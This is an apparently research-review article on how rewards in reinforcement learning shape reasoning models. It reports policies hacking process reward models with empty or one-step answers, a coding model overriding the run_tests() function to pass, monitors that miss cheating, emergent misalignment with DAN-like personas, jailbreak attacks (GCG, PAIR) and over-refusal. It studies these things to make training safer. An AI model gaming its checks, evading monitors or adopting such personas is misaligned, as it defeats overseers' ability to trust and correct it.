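In the second failure, solutions slowly grew longer. One that took 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later on. If each version contains one wrong step, the share of correct steps rises from 18/19 to 38/39, which adds only 0.011 to the reward. But when all the responses in a group get the same final verdict, their rewards differ only because of this share, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns these small differences into advantages of the usual size. Rahman and colleagues got better results by dropping the share and using the final verdict alone.

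They also found that a reward model with a higher benchmark score did not train a better policy. A version that labelled the steps without explaining its labels was slightly better at finding errors, with an F1 of 67.5% against 65.7% for the version that wrote out its checks. However, the policy trained with it reached 44.1%, compared with 47.4% for the policy trained with the version that wrote out its checks. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that an accurate reward model can be poor at training a policy.

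### Labels that change the trick

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, built two reward models from the same language model and the same set of solutions. The supervised one learned from existing step-by-step labels. The unsupervised one learned from the language model's own judgement of each step, measured by the probabilities it gave to a plus or a minus sign after the step. They then used each reward model to train three policies on MATH, a collection of competition problems that is easier than the AIME, with three random seeds for each pairing of reward model and policy. The reward was approximately the lowest step score, and the runs lasted up to 532 updates.

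All three policies learned to exploit the supervised model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 updates and the 1.5-billion-parameter version after several hundred. They ended up writing empty or nearly empty responses, and two line breaks with no text earned a reward of about 0.65.

The unsupervised model did better. Both policies specialised in mathematics finished training without any sign of hacking. The smaller one averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% after training on correct answers alone. The third policy, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, began to exploit the reward after about 100 updates by writing one step and stopping. Asked to solve |2*n* − 7| = 3, it correctly explained that an absolute value leads to two cases and wrote down both equations, but did not solve them. The reward model gave this response a score of 0.99.

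Even training against the supervised model improved the 1.5-billion-parameter policy before the collapse. The last checkpoints saved before the policy began hacking averaged 45.8%, also better than training on correct answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves also rise before they fall, but here the fall was abrupt. It was also easy to see, because the reward and the KL divergence jumped while the responses became much shorter, so somebody monitoring response length could have stopped the run in time.

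To prevent collapse, Gadetsky and colleagues added a reward for correct answers on 10% of the problems, following the advice of the researchers who had designed their training method. All the policies trained with the supervised model still collapsed, one of them earlier than before. One likely reason is that empty responses were still rewarded on the other 90% of the problems. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding correct answers on a larger share of the problems might have worked better.

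The unsupervised reward model was harder to exploit than the supervised one, but the two differed in both their labels and their training method. To separate these factors, a third reward model was trained by the supervised method on labels that the unsupervised model had produced. With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B stopped writing empty responses and instead put a complete solution into one long step, so that it had only one score to keep high. This change in the exploit suggests that the labels mattered more than the training method, although the comparison used only one policy.

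That last trick may not have harmed the reasoning. In the published example, the policy breaks the rule about separating steps, but it solves an inequality correctly and checks its answer.

Before training, a developer could score a few degenerate texts (an empty trace, a lone opening sentence, a good trace followed by an unrelated one) to check whether the classifier gives any of them a high score. If the reward favours shortcuts, an empty trace could count as either the intended behaviour or a hack, because a model that answers without any working has skipped every step. The developer has to decide which it is before the run starts.

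### Penalising or discarding flagged responses

Developers can also leave a flawed reward in place and use a second classifier, called a monitor, to catch responses that exploit it. A programming experiment with Qwen3-4B compared two ways to use the monitor's output. The model wrote code without a reasoning trace, so the results concern remedies for the flawed reward rather than reasoning.

The prompts stated that a function called run_tests() would check the solution. If the model's code defined a function with the same name, it replaced the real one, and a wrong solution could pass. Before training, Qwen did this or attempted it in 0.09% of its responses, less than a quarter of the rate at which the arithmetic experiment's classifier flagged traces. Yet the model discovered the loophole in every run without a monitor, usually within 80 to 100 steps, and after 200 steps it cheated on 79%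 of test problems. At the initial rate, with 256 responses per step, an attempt would occur only about once every four steps, so roughly twenty examples may have been enough to start the spread. The conditions were favourable because a successful hack received the same reward as a correct solution, correct solutions were scarce, and the learning rate was 70 times the one in the arithmetic experiment.

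The researchers tried two remedies, a penalty and screening, with several monitors and ran each combination with three random seeds. The penalty subtracted the value of a correct solution from the reward of any flagged response. Screening left flagged responses out of the update.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept cheating at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. The difference was larger with imperfect monitors. Across all runs, four with screening ended with cheating rates above 20%, compared with one with a penalty. Screening only withholds the reward for a flagged response, so training does not make that response less likely. Screening also does not discourage related behaviour, and responses that solved the problem correctly but also replaced the checking function continued to earn the full reward.

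Screening harmed the policy's programming ability less than a penalty did. At equal monitor accuracy, the policy's rate of solving problems honestly was about 2.3 percentage points higher with screening (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). When the monitor wrongly flags a good solution, screening discards it, whereas a penalty trains the policy to avoid it.

A monitor's overall accuracy predicted how well the policy learned to program, but not whether it learned to cheat. One monitor, a probe, was a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It was right only 80% of the time during training, yet no run with the probe and a penalty learned to cheat. With a perfect monitor that had 10% of its verdicts deliberately reversed, one run in three learned to cheat. Another monitor, a language model asked for a verdict, was right only about half the time, but it caught 85 to 95%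 of the cheating, and most of its errors were false alarms. With a penalty, this monitor also kept cheating low, but the policy learned to program considerably less well.

The size of the penalty explains how a 90% accurate monitor can fail. A correct solution earned 3 points and correct formatting 0.5. If the monitor misses a share *m* of the cheating and the penalty is *P*, a cheating response earns on average

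$$3.5 - (1-m)P$$

With *m* = 0.1 and *P* = 3, cheating earns 0.8 on average. On a problem that the policy solves honestly a fifth of the time, the average response earns about 1.1, so training discourages cheating. On a problem that it never solves, honest attempts earn 0.5, so cheating is the better choice unless *P* is greater than 3/(1 − *m*), or 3.33 here. The researchers suggest a penalty of 4, though a larger penalty also makes each false alarm take away more reward.

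The results also depended heavily on chance. Most runs ended with either almost no cheating or a cheating rate of 40 to 60%, so the average over three seeds can be a rate that no run produced. If a safeguard fails in one run out of three, a researcher who runs it once has a two-in-three chance of seeing it work.

A policy's responses can make a monitor less accurate. The language model used as a monitor was right on 67% of examples set aside before training but on about half during training, and it did worst on long responses. In one screening run, the policy's responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens, far longer than in the other runs. The monitor then flagged nearly all of them, and almost all of the few it missed were cheating. Screening would favour long responses because the monitor missed long cheating responses more often than short ones, but one run can't establish that this weakness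 caused the growth in length.

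## Experiments in which rewards changed how safely a model reasons

A policy can earn a higher reward without reasoning any better, so showing that a reward changed the reasoning requires a separate measurement. Several experiments included one, some while rewarding wrong or harmful text and others while rewarding safe text. The models' reasoning became safer in some experiments and less safe in others.

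### Rewarding wrong answers

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used reinforcement learning to make OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini give bad answers. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad output makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects. Earlier work had produced this effect by supervised fine-tuning. For example, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming after it was fine-tuned to write insecure code.

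Wang and colleagues trained the ordinary o3-mini and a "helpful-only" version, which had received no safety data but still refused some requests. The experiment covered code, health, law and car maintenance. A language model graded the responses by following written instructions. For each subject, one set of instructions rewarded inaccurate responses and another rewarded accurate ones as a control.

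All the models learned to earn nearly the full reward, except one rewarded for wrong health advice. The researchers then tested the models with 44 prompts on other subjects, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A GPT-4o grader flagged responses that showed an intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts, and the researchers read samples to confirm the flags. Models rewarded for wrong answers became more misaligned and less coherent as training went on. The published results therefore come from the last checkpoint with under 5% incoherent responses, which may be well before the end of a run.

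The reasoning traces changed too. Before training, o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT in its traces. After being rewarded for wrong answers, it adopted another character in some traces, such as "AntiGPT", a "bad boy" persona, or DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character that people use to get around a model's safety training. According to a grader based on o3-mini, models rewarded for wrong advice mentioned such characters on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice.

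The model was rewarded for wrong answers, not for adopting a persona. But a policy gradient raises the probability of every token in a high-scoring response, including those in the reasoning trace, so rewarding only the answer still trains the reasoning. If traces that adopt a villainous character more often end in bad advice, training reinforces the character along with the advice. Wang and colleagues add that a reward is a single number that carries very little information, so misalignment of this general kind must be "easy to specify". They suggest that the model already had some representation of it.

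Mentions of a persona are a narrow measure of unsafe reasoning, because a trace can plan bad advice without naming any character, and one that does name a character may still reach its answer in some other way. The reward was also artificial. In models that had learned to hack the reward on real coding tasks, the researchers found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

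After reinforcement learning, the helpful-only version of o3-mini, which had not been safety-trained, was substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. After supervised fine-tuning, the two versions of GPT-4o were about equally misaligned. Wang and colleagues suspect that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the training data are the model's own outputs. This agrees with the theory of policy gradients, in which a behaviour spreads more slowly if it is rarer at the start. However, the two comparisons used different models as well as different training methods, so the evidence for this explanation is only suggestive.

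In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with a harmfulness judge to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model in the arithmetic experiment. They report that the model complied with a quarter to a third of harmful requests before this training and over nine in ten after it.

### One reward for harmful reasoning and another for a safe answer

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, rewarded harmful content in the reasoning trace to improve the model's answers. They wanted to reduce over-refusal, in which a safety-trained model refuses a harmless request that looks dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. In their view, such a model's trace is often a "rubber stamp" for a predetermined response. A model that thought through the dangerous reading of a request might better distinguish it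 from the harmless one.

Kim and Kumar first checked how often existing models produce the behaviour they wanted, a harmful reasoning trace followed by a safe answer. Four open models with between 1.7 and 20 billion parameters answered 1,000 harmful prompts. OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that scores text for categories such as hate and violence, then scored each trace and answer. The behaviour was rare, because most traces fell into the lowest of five bands of harmfulness and more harmful traces tended to come with more harmful answers.

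For a harmful prompt, they used two rewards. Let *M* be the highest score that the Moderation API gives a text in any category, from 0 to 1. Then

$$r_{\text{trace}} = \min\left(M(\text{trace}),\ 0.3\right), \qquad r_{\text{answer}} = 1 - M(\text{answer})$$

Because of the cap of 0.3, a trace gets no extra reward for more extreme content. Half of the training prompts were harmless. For these, the reward measured helpfulness as the average of a general reward model's score and GPT-5-mini's judgement of whether the response was a refusal.

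The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had been warm-started on long, exploratory traces about harmful requests. Training used GRPO with eight responses per prompt and a KL weight of 0.001.

In the first version, Kim and Kumar added the two rewards and applied the sum to the whole response. The answers soon became about as safe as they could be, and the policy could then increase its reward only through the trace. Traces became more harmful than intended, including on harmless prompts, where the answers also became less helpful.

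The second version dropped responses whose answers already had the maximum safety score, so that the two rewards would improve at a similar pace. This time the traces became less harmful, although the reward was meant to make them more harmful. Safe answers usually followed safe traces, so rewarding safe answers made harmful traces less common.

An invented example shows the difficulty. Response A has a harmful trace (0.3) and a fairly unsafe answer (0.5), for a total of 0.8. Response B has a harmless trace (0) and a safe answer (0.9), for a total of 0.9. With only these two responses in a group, GRPO gives the following advantages:

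| Reward | Trace of A | Answer of A | Trace of B | Answer of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sum for the whole response | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Separate rewards for trace and answer | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

When the rewards are summed, training discourages the harmful trace because an unsafe answer followed it. When they are separate, training reinforces A's trace and B's answer, the combination Kim and Kumar were looking for.

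Their final version therefore computed a separate mean, standard deviation and advantage for each part. It also left out responses whose answer had an advantage of zero. Kim and Kumar call these "process rewards", although the rewards score two segments rather than every step. With these changes, harmfulness in the traces rose but did not grow uncontrollably, and the answers stayed safe.

### How well the competing rewards worked

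Because training with competing objectives can swing back and forth, Kim and Kumar trained four models and averaged their weights. They did the same for the versions trained with other rewards. They named the final model SEAR-1.5B.

They measured safety with two automated attacks on prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply, and PAIR has another language model repeatedly rewrite the request. They measured compliance on three sets of harmless requests that look suspicious, using a separate evaluator, StrongReject, to detect refusals. They combined the safety rate *s* and the compliance rate *c* as √((*s*² + *c*²)/2).

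| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Reward for a safe answer only | 0.892 |
| TARS-7B, an earlier and larger model | 0.909 |
| Sum of both rewards | 0.910 |
| SEAR-1.5B | 0.930 |

Adding a reward based on the harmfulness of the reasoning improved the result by 0.018, and separating the two rewards improved it by another 0.020. Process rewards therefore helped, but Kim and Kumar's description of them as "crucial" seems too strong, since the summed reward also beat the reward for safe answers alone and matched a much larger model.

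A model can also get a high combined score while doing much worse on one measure than the other. A model that resisted every attack but refused 21% of the harmless requests would score about 0.90, the same as one that resisted 90% of attacks and complied with 90% of harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score 0.71.

According to the Moderation API, SEAR-1.5B wrote harmful traces far more often than other safety-trained models. But the API also supplied the reward, so SEAR-1.5B could have learned a trick that worked only on that classifier. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no part in the reward, rated the relevance of SEAR-1.5B's traces to harmful prompts at 0.866 out of 1, almost the same as for the starting model (0.865). Given a trace and ten possible prompts, Gemini could also identify the prompt the trace was written for. A policy that had learned one stock phrase with a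 high harmfulness score would probably have failed this test.

In a published example about blackmail, the trace begins to plan the crime, notes that the answer should be a refusal, goes back to planning, and finally decides to refuse. The answer is safe, but the recovery is less orderly than Kim and Kumar's comparison with correcting a mistake in mathematics would suggest.

They also tested whether the model could recover from harmful reasoning it had not written. Another model, edited to remove its refusals, wrote the first few sentences of the trace, and the tested model continued from there. The scores measure how safe the final answers were on two sets of harmful prompts.

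| Model | ClearHarm | Fortress |
|---|---|---|
| SEAR-1.5B | 0.901 | 0.815 |
| Sum of both rewards | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Reward for a safe answer only | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.752 | 0.659 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.610 | 0.677 |

Each of the three rewards produced a model that recovered better than Qwen3-32B, which is about twenty times as large. The differences between the rewards are small, and the Moderation API also graded this test, so the results are weak evidence that any one reward works better than the others.

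Supervised fine-tuning worked less well than reinforcement learning. Kim and Kumar fine-tuned the same starting model on artificial traces that began harmfully and then turned towards a safe answer, but the resulting model was much easier to attack. On five general benchmarks, including mathematics and science questions, SEAR-1.5B scored higher on average than the models trained with the two other rewards.

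This is the most direct evidence that a classifier reward can make harmful content more common in reasoning. Conditions were favourable because the warm start had made the traces varied and the reward rose continuously up to the cap, so a slightly more harmful trace received a slightly higher reward. The reward for safe answers kept the harmful content out of the final response. Anyone who can read the trace can still see the plan for blackmail, so the method suits only systems that hide their reasoning from users.

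### A reward for safe answers that leaves the reasoning free

SEAR-1.5B builds on TARS, a recipe described by Kim, Tajwar and colleagues in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025). TARS rewards safe answers on harmful prompts and helpful answers on harmless ones. It checks that the reasoning tags are in the right place but does not score what the trace contains. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which does not normally write a separate reasoning trace.

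The recipe depends on three design choices. The first is a light warm start, in which Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 3,600 reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 had written for 1,000 harmful prompts. The traces were meant to teach the model to reason in varied ways, so they did not have to be perfectly safe. A heavier warm start, with twice as many passes through the data and a learning rate about three times as high, made the model's responses less varied, and reinforcement learning then led to a worse trade-off between safety and refusals.

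When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly reached its maximum, the responses became very short, and the model refused harmless requests too. This is a simple form of reward hacking, because a refusal is safe on every harmful prompt and requires no thought. They added ordinary requests and harmless requests that look harmful, and tried mixtures with between 10% and 90% harmful prompts. A larger share of harmful prompts made the model safer but also increased refusals and shortened the traces.

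The remaining choice was to use separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, the reward was 1 if the answer's highest Moderation API score was below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that score. The threshold was meant to leave room for exploration. It also prevents GRPO from magnifying meaningless differences, such as that between scores of 0.03 and 0.05. On harmless prompts, a general reward model scored how well the answer completed the task. The evidence for this choice is weaker than for the others, because using the general reward model on all prompts led to nearly the same trade-off, though over a narrower range.

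Reinforcement learning made three passes over 2,000 prompts, with eight responses per prompt in each pass, for about 48,000 responses. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶, the same as in the arithmetic experiment. That rate is therefore high enough to change a model's behaviour, at least in a smaller model trained on this many responses.

For comparison, Kim and colleagues continued training the warm-started model on the same prompts by supervised fine-tuning and by direct preference optimisation. They also trained a version by reinforcement learning without reasoning traces. TARS achieved the best trade-off between resisting attacks on HarmBench and answering the harmless questions in XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal. It even outperformed 8-billion-parameter Llama models, including one with a specialised defence against attacks. On tasks unrelated to safety, it kept more of its ability than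 the models trained by supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, and sometimes did better than the original model.

The next table compares TARS with supervised fine-tuning, for models trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The safety rates include only responses that properly mark the end of the reasoning.

| Attack | Measure | TARS | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
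| GCG | Responses with the marker | 68.65% | 91.85% |
| GCG | Safe, if the marker is present | 92.79% | 82.73% |
| PAIR | Responses with the marker | 99.89% | 94.79% |
| PAIR | Safe, if the marker is present | 94.45% | 72.97% |

The GCG attack disrupted the format of almost a third of TARS's responses. Of these, 83.82% were still safe, compared with 78.90% for supervised fine-tuning, so TARS's higher safety rate did not come merely from excluding the broken responses.

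Kim and colleagues graded the attacks with HarmBench's classifier and refusals with StrongReject. Neither grader had supplied the reward, which makes these results more convincing than those from tests that use the Moderation API for both reward and grading.

### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

*Beyond SFT* examines whether reinforcement learning is generally better than supervised fine-tuning at making reasoning models safe. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the reasoning trace and the answer together. Training used REINFORCE++, a policy gradient method that clips updates as PPO does but has no value model.

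The main baseline was supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1, a set of prompts with safe reasoning traces. The reinforcement learning runs used the same prompts without the traces. AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, gives a safety score between 0 and 1. AIR-Bench measures the share of risky requests that the model refuses. The last column averages the published accuracy scores on four mathematics and science tests.

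| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before | 0.37 | 0.26 | 54.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 54.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 0.73 | 0.40 | 67.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 68.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 68.5% |

Reinforcement learning had the better average in every comparison, but supervised fine-tuning achieved most of the same safety gain on the DeepSeek model. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 also didn't lower average reasoning accuracy. The paper's warning that fine-tuning harms reasoning applies mainly to its other data sets, such as R2D-R1, which lowered the DeepSeek model's average reasoning accuracy to 50.6%. Contrastive pivot optimisation, a preference-based method, made Qwen3-8B almost as safe as reinforcement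 learning did, with scores of 0.79 and 0.55, but did worse on all four reasoning tests.

A better argument for reinforcement learning is that it does not need example traces suited to the model. STAR-1's traces came from DeepSeek-R1, and fine-tuning on them raised the AttaQ score by 0.39 for the DeepSeek model but by only 0.02 for IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny, which has a different architecture and training history. Reinforcement learning also improved Granite in most categories of harm.

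A different reward model graded AttaQ, and GPT-4o graded AIR-Bench, so the Skywork model did not grade its own results. But the comparison includes no test of over-refusal. AIR-Bench counts refusals as safe, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. The reasoning tests make that unlikely, but the model may still have started refusing harmless questions about topics such as medicines or security.

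The paper also looks for a change in the reasoning itself, using the entropy of the next token:

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j} \log_2 p_{t,j}$$

Here *p*ₜ,ⱼ is the probability of token *j* at position *t*. A model choosing among eight equally likely tokens would have an entropy of 3 bits, and an entropy near zero means the model is almost certain of the next token. The measurement covers words that often introduce a change of direction, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". All the models processed the traces written by the original DeepSeek model, so that they could be compared on identical text.

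| Model | Unsafe prompts (AttaQ) | Mathematics (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.12 | 2.73 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.09 | 3.00 |

According to the paper, reinforcement learning suppresses exploration on unsafe prompts but preserves it in mathematics. The mathematics column supports this, although fine-tuning on STAR-1 lowered entropy there without lowering accuracy on the same test. The column for unsafe prompts is harder to interpret because entropy was already low before training and supervised fine-tuning produced a similar fall. Low entropy also shows only that a model is certain, and a model could be equally certain about continuing towards a harmful answer. The safety scores are better evidence that the reasoning moved away from harmful answers.

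### When all the sampled responses agree

Rewards for safety can also fail because GRPO provides no training signal when all the responses in a group get the same score. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* found that all eight responses were unsafe in about half of the groups in its training runs.

This is far more than we would expect from the average rate alone. If the model gave a harmful response 38% of the time on every prompt, all eight responses would be harmful in fewer than one group in two thousand. The model must therefore have been unsafe almost every time on some prompts. An average taken before training is little help in predicting how many groups will be useful unless it is broken down by prompt.

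The paper also describes what may happen on those prompts when the objective includes an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied output. With no difference in reward, only the KL penalty and the entropy bonus affect the policy. The best policy over the unsafe responses is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_H}$$

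where λ_KL and λ_H are the weights on the penalty and the bonus. If they are equal, α is 0.5. Two unsafe responses whose probabilities had a ratio of four to one would end up at two to one, so the model would become more varied without becoming safer. In the paper's runs, unsafe responses to difficult prompts did become more varied while remaining common. Without an entropy bonus, α is 1 and this mechanism disappears.

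The proposed remedy, Beacon, makes four changes to GRPO. It discards the quarter of responses with the least contrast in advantage, and adds a supervised loss on a safe example response for each harmful prompt. It rewards safety on harmful prompts but requires answers to harmless prompts to be useful as well. Finally, it applies a KL penalty only on harmless prompts, so that the penalty does not restrict the model on harmful prompts, where its behaviour needs to change.

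The table gives the results before training, after ordinary GRPO and after Beacon. The harmful response rate is the average of three benchmarks, calculated from the published scores, and over-refusal is the rate on XSTest.

| Model | Harmful responses (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8 → 33.0 → 1.9 | 0.8 → 0.8 → 1.2 | 74.5 → 75.7 → 78.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 → 20.0 → 2.1 | 0.4 → 2.0 → 1.2 | 76.1 → 78.1 → 80.6 |
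| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9 → 30.8 → 21.5 | 1.2 → 6.4 → 0.4 | 69.2 → 67.5 → 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0 → 13.0 → 8.2 | 0.4 → 25.6 → 0.4 | 67.7 → 63.3 → 67.9 |

Ordinary GRPO reduced harmful responses much more in the DeepSeek models, which initially gave them a little over half the time, than in the Qwen models. This fits the theory, because groups are most likely to be mixed when the rate of harmful responses is near 50%, but the two families also differ in many other ways. The larger DeepSeek model gave fewer harmful responses after training, but it also refused a quarter of the harmless requests.

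These figures also complicate the conclusion of *Beyond SFT*, because neither supervised training nor reinforcement learning was consistently better. The supervised method THINKSAFE, in which a model learns from its own filtered responses, reduced Qwen3-8B's harmful responses to 5.6%, compared with 20.0% for ordinary GRPO. On both DeepSeek models, however, GRPO produced fewer harmful responses.

Beacon improves results substantially, but most of the improvement may not come from fixing collapsed groups, in which every response has the same score. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO had an average error of 15.52% over the three harmful benchmarks and XSTest, while GRPO with only the filter for low-contrast responses had 5.16%. The filter cannot help with collapsed groups, so it must have helped in some other way, unless the two runs also used different rewards. Adding the supervised examples then cut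 the error to 2.36% and raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24% to 50%. Supervised examples are expected to have this effect when safe responses are rare.

Beacon's reward came from ArmoRM, a reward model that scored both the trace and the answer. Llama Guard 3 judged harmful responses, and WildGuard, another guard model, judged refusals. Llama Guard 3 is a poor judge of reasoning traces, so the additional checks on Qwen3-8B by GPT-6 and human annotators are important. Beacon's average error was 2.10% in the GPT-6 check and 1.94% in the human check, close to the original 1.88%. Ordinary GRPO did much worse, with errors of 16.45% and 16.78%.

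### How common the behaviour was before training

The rewarded behaviour was much more common at the start of some experiments than others. The experiments also used different tests and graders, so their figures are comparable only in rough size. In the programming experiment, Qwen3-4B could pass a test by replacing the function that checked its solution.

| Experiment | Rewarded behaviour | Before | After |
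|---|---|---|---|
| Programming with a loophole, no monitor | Cheating on the test | 0.09% | 79% |
| Shortcut arithmetic | Shortcuts in the trace | 0.2–0.5% | 0.3–0.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | A quarter to a third | Over nine in ten |
| *Beyond SFT* | Refusing risky requests | 26% and 40% | 66% and 58% |
| *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, ordinary GRPO | Safe responses to harmful requests | 42–74% | 67–87% |

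Most successful training towards safety began with a behaviour the model already showed in a quarter to three quarters of its responses. In the single-logit model, the gradient is about 48 times as large when the behaviour appears in 26% of responses as when it appears in 0.4%. A batch of 16 responses would also contain about four examples of the behaviour at 26% and usually none at 0.4%.

The starting points also helped in the other experiments, although these do not report a comparable percentage. In TARS, a reward for safe answers reached its maximum quickly when all the prompts were harmful, so safe answers cannot have been hard for the model to find. Kim and Kumar wanted a behaviour that was rare in existing models, but they used a warm start and a reward that gave credit for small changes. Among the o3-mini models, the version without safety training was presumably more likely to write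 harmful text from the start, and it became more misaligned.

A behaviour that is rare at the start of training can still spread. The programming experiment began with the rarest behaviour, but it used larger batches and a much higher learning rate than the arithmetic experiment, so training had far more opportunity to reinforce that behaviour.

More of these experiments succeeded in teaching safe reasoning than unsafe reasoning. This may be because unsafe reasoning is harder to teach, or only because it was rarer when training began. The experiments don't show which, because none trained the same model towards both safe and unsafe reasoning from equal starting rates.

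## What developers report about rewards that read the reasoning

Most of the experiments so far used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Some companies that train much larger models have also reported whether their rewards read the reasoning trace. DeepSeek-AI rewarded the content of traces on purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic say they try to avoid this, but both have done it by accident. These reports cover widely used models, but each company chose what to disclose and seldom trained a second model without the reward for comparison.

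### Where DeepSeek-AI scored the trace

DeepSeek-AI used programs to check the answer and the format in mathematics, programming and logic, instead of a learned reward. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company explains that it had seen policies hack learned reward models during large-scale training, whether those models judged the final answer or individual steps. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing power. Its smaller experiments with process reward models ran into the same problem.

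DeepSeek-AI used learned rewards on general prompts. The helpfulness model evaluated only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while the safety model also evaluated the reasoning trace, to catch harmful content there. DeepSeek-AI included general prompts only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that more steps with a learned preference reward could lead to reward hacking. In one example, the helpfulness reward rose while the language model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. This happened although the helpfulness model did not evaluate the trace, so hiding the trace from a reward model is evidently not enough to protect the quality of the reasoning.

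Another reward, computed without a classifier, was the share of words in the trace that belonged to the target language. A trace with 90 English words and 10 Chinese ones would earn 0.9 on an English question. DeepSeek-AI added this reward because its models tended to mix the two languages, and tested it by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The traces stayed consistent with the reward but became more and more mixed without it. With the reward, mathematics scores were about the same and programming scores were slightly lower.

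This is a proper comparison, but it measures the downside of a reward that counts words, not one that judges safety. It also shows that traces can become harder to read when no reward applies to them.

### Arguments for and against rewarding safe traces

The case for rewarding safe traces is strongest when users can read them. DeepSeek-AI published R1 for anyone to run, so a dangerous recipe in a trace can reach a user even if the answer is a refusal. A company that runs a model on its own servers can hide the trace or check it with a monitor before showing it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes monitors whose warnings lead the developer to block a response, replace an action with a safer one or review the case more closely. Someone who runs an open model can run it without such a monitor.

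The main reason for restraint is that penalising flagged thoughts can remove the sign of bad behaviour without removing the behaviour. If developers don't reward the reasoning trace directly, it may still contain what the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intent to misbehave. Even then, the trace may not describe how the model reached its answer.

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 advise developers not to let automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, graders should still penalise models that exploit their test environments, and a separate system should watch for misaligned actions. A grader can thus penalise cheating that shows up in the model's actions, while a monitor reads the reasoning without affecting the reward.

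The separation isn't complete, because the guidelines also propose that serious alerts automatically pause a training run. If developers then change the training until the alerts stop, the monitor's verdicts still influence the model, though far less directly than a reward would.

Developers who keep graders away from the trace can also still shape the reasoning in other ways. OpenAI says a method called deliberative alignment enables its earlier models o3 and o4-mini to reason about its safety policies when a prompt may be unsafe. DeepSeek-AI chose a conversational style with short paragraphs for some of the traces it used in supervised fine-tuning.

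### Traces that reached the reward by accident

A company can wrongly believe that its rewards ignore the reasoning trace. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a note to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card saying that it had continued to refrain from training on the chain of thought (CoT). The next spring, it reported a mistake in the training of later models. Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that it had exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's traces to the reward function. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, gives the details.

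The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples to the reward, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also reached the reward, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this.

Redwood thinks checking 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the larger error. A sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one trace if 8% of the inputs contain one, but only about a 1% chance if 0.01% do. For rarer errors, Redwood suggests changing only the trace and checking whether the reward changes. A program could run that test on a very large number of examples.

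The effect on the models is less clear. Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but that the accidents are not the main cause. Claude models sometimes reason in the answer, where rewards apply as usual, and habits learned there may carry over to the reasoning trace.

A reader commenting below the post quotes a statement that the exposure affected only computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. The reader wonders whether the model controls its trace better in software engineering, which is not on that list, than in the three affected areas. Comparing affected and unaffected tasks is a possible test that would take less compute than training the model again, but the tasks differ in other ways, and what the model learned on one kind of task could spread to the rest.

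### OpenAI's checks after its own mistake

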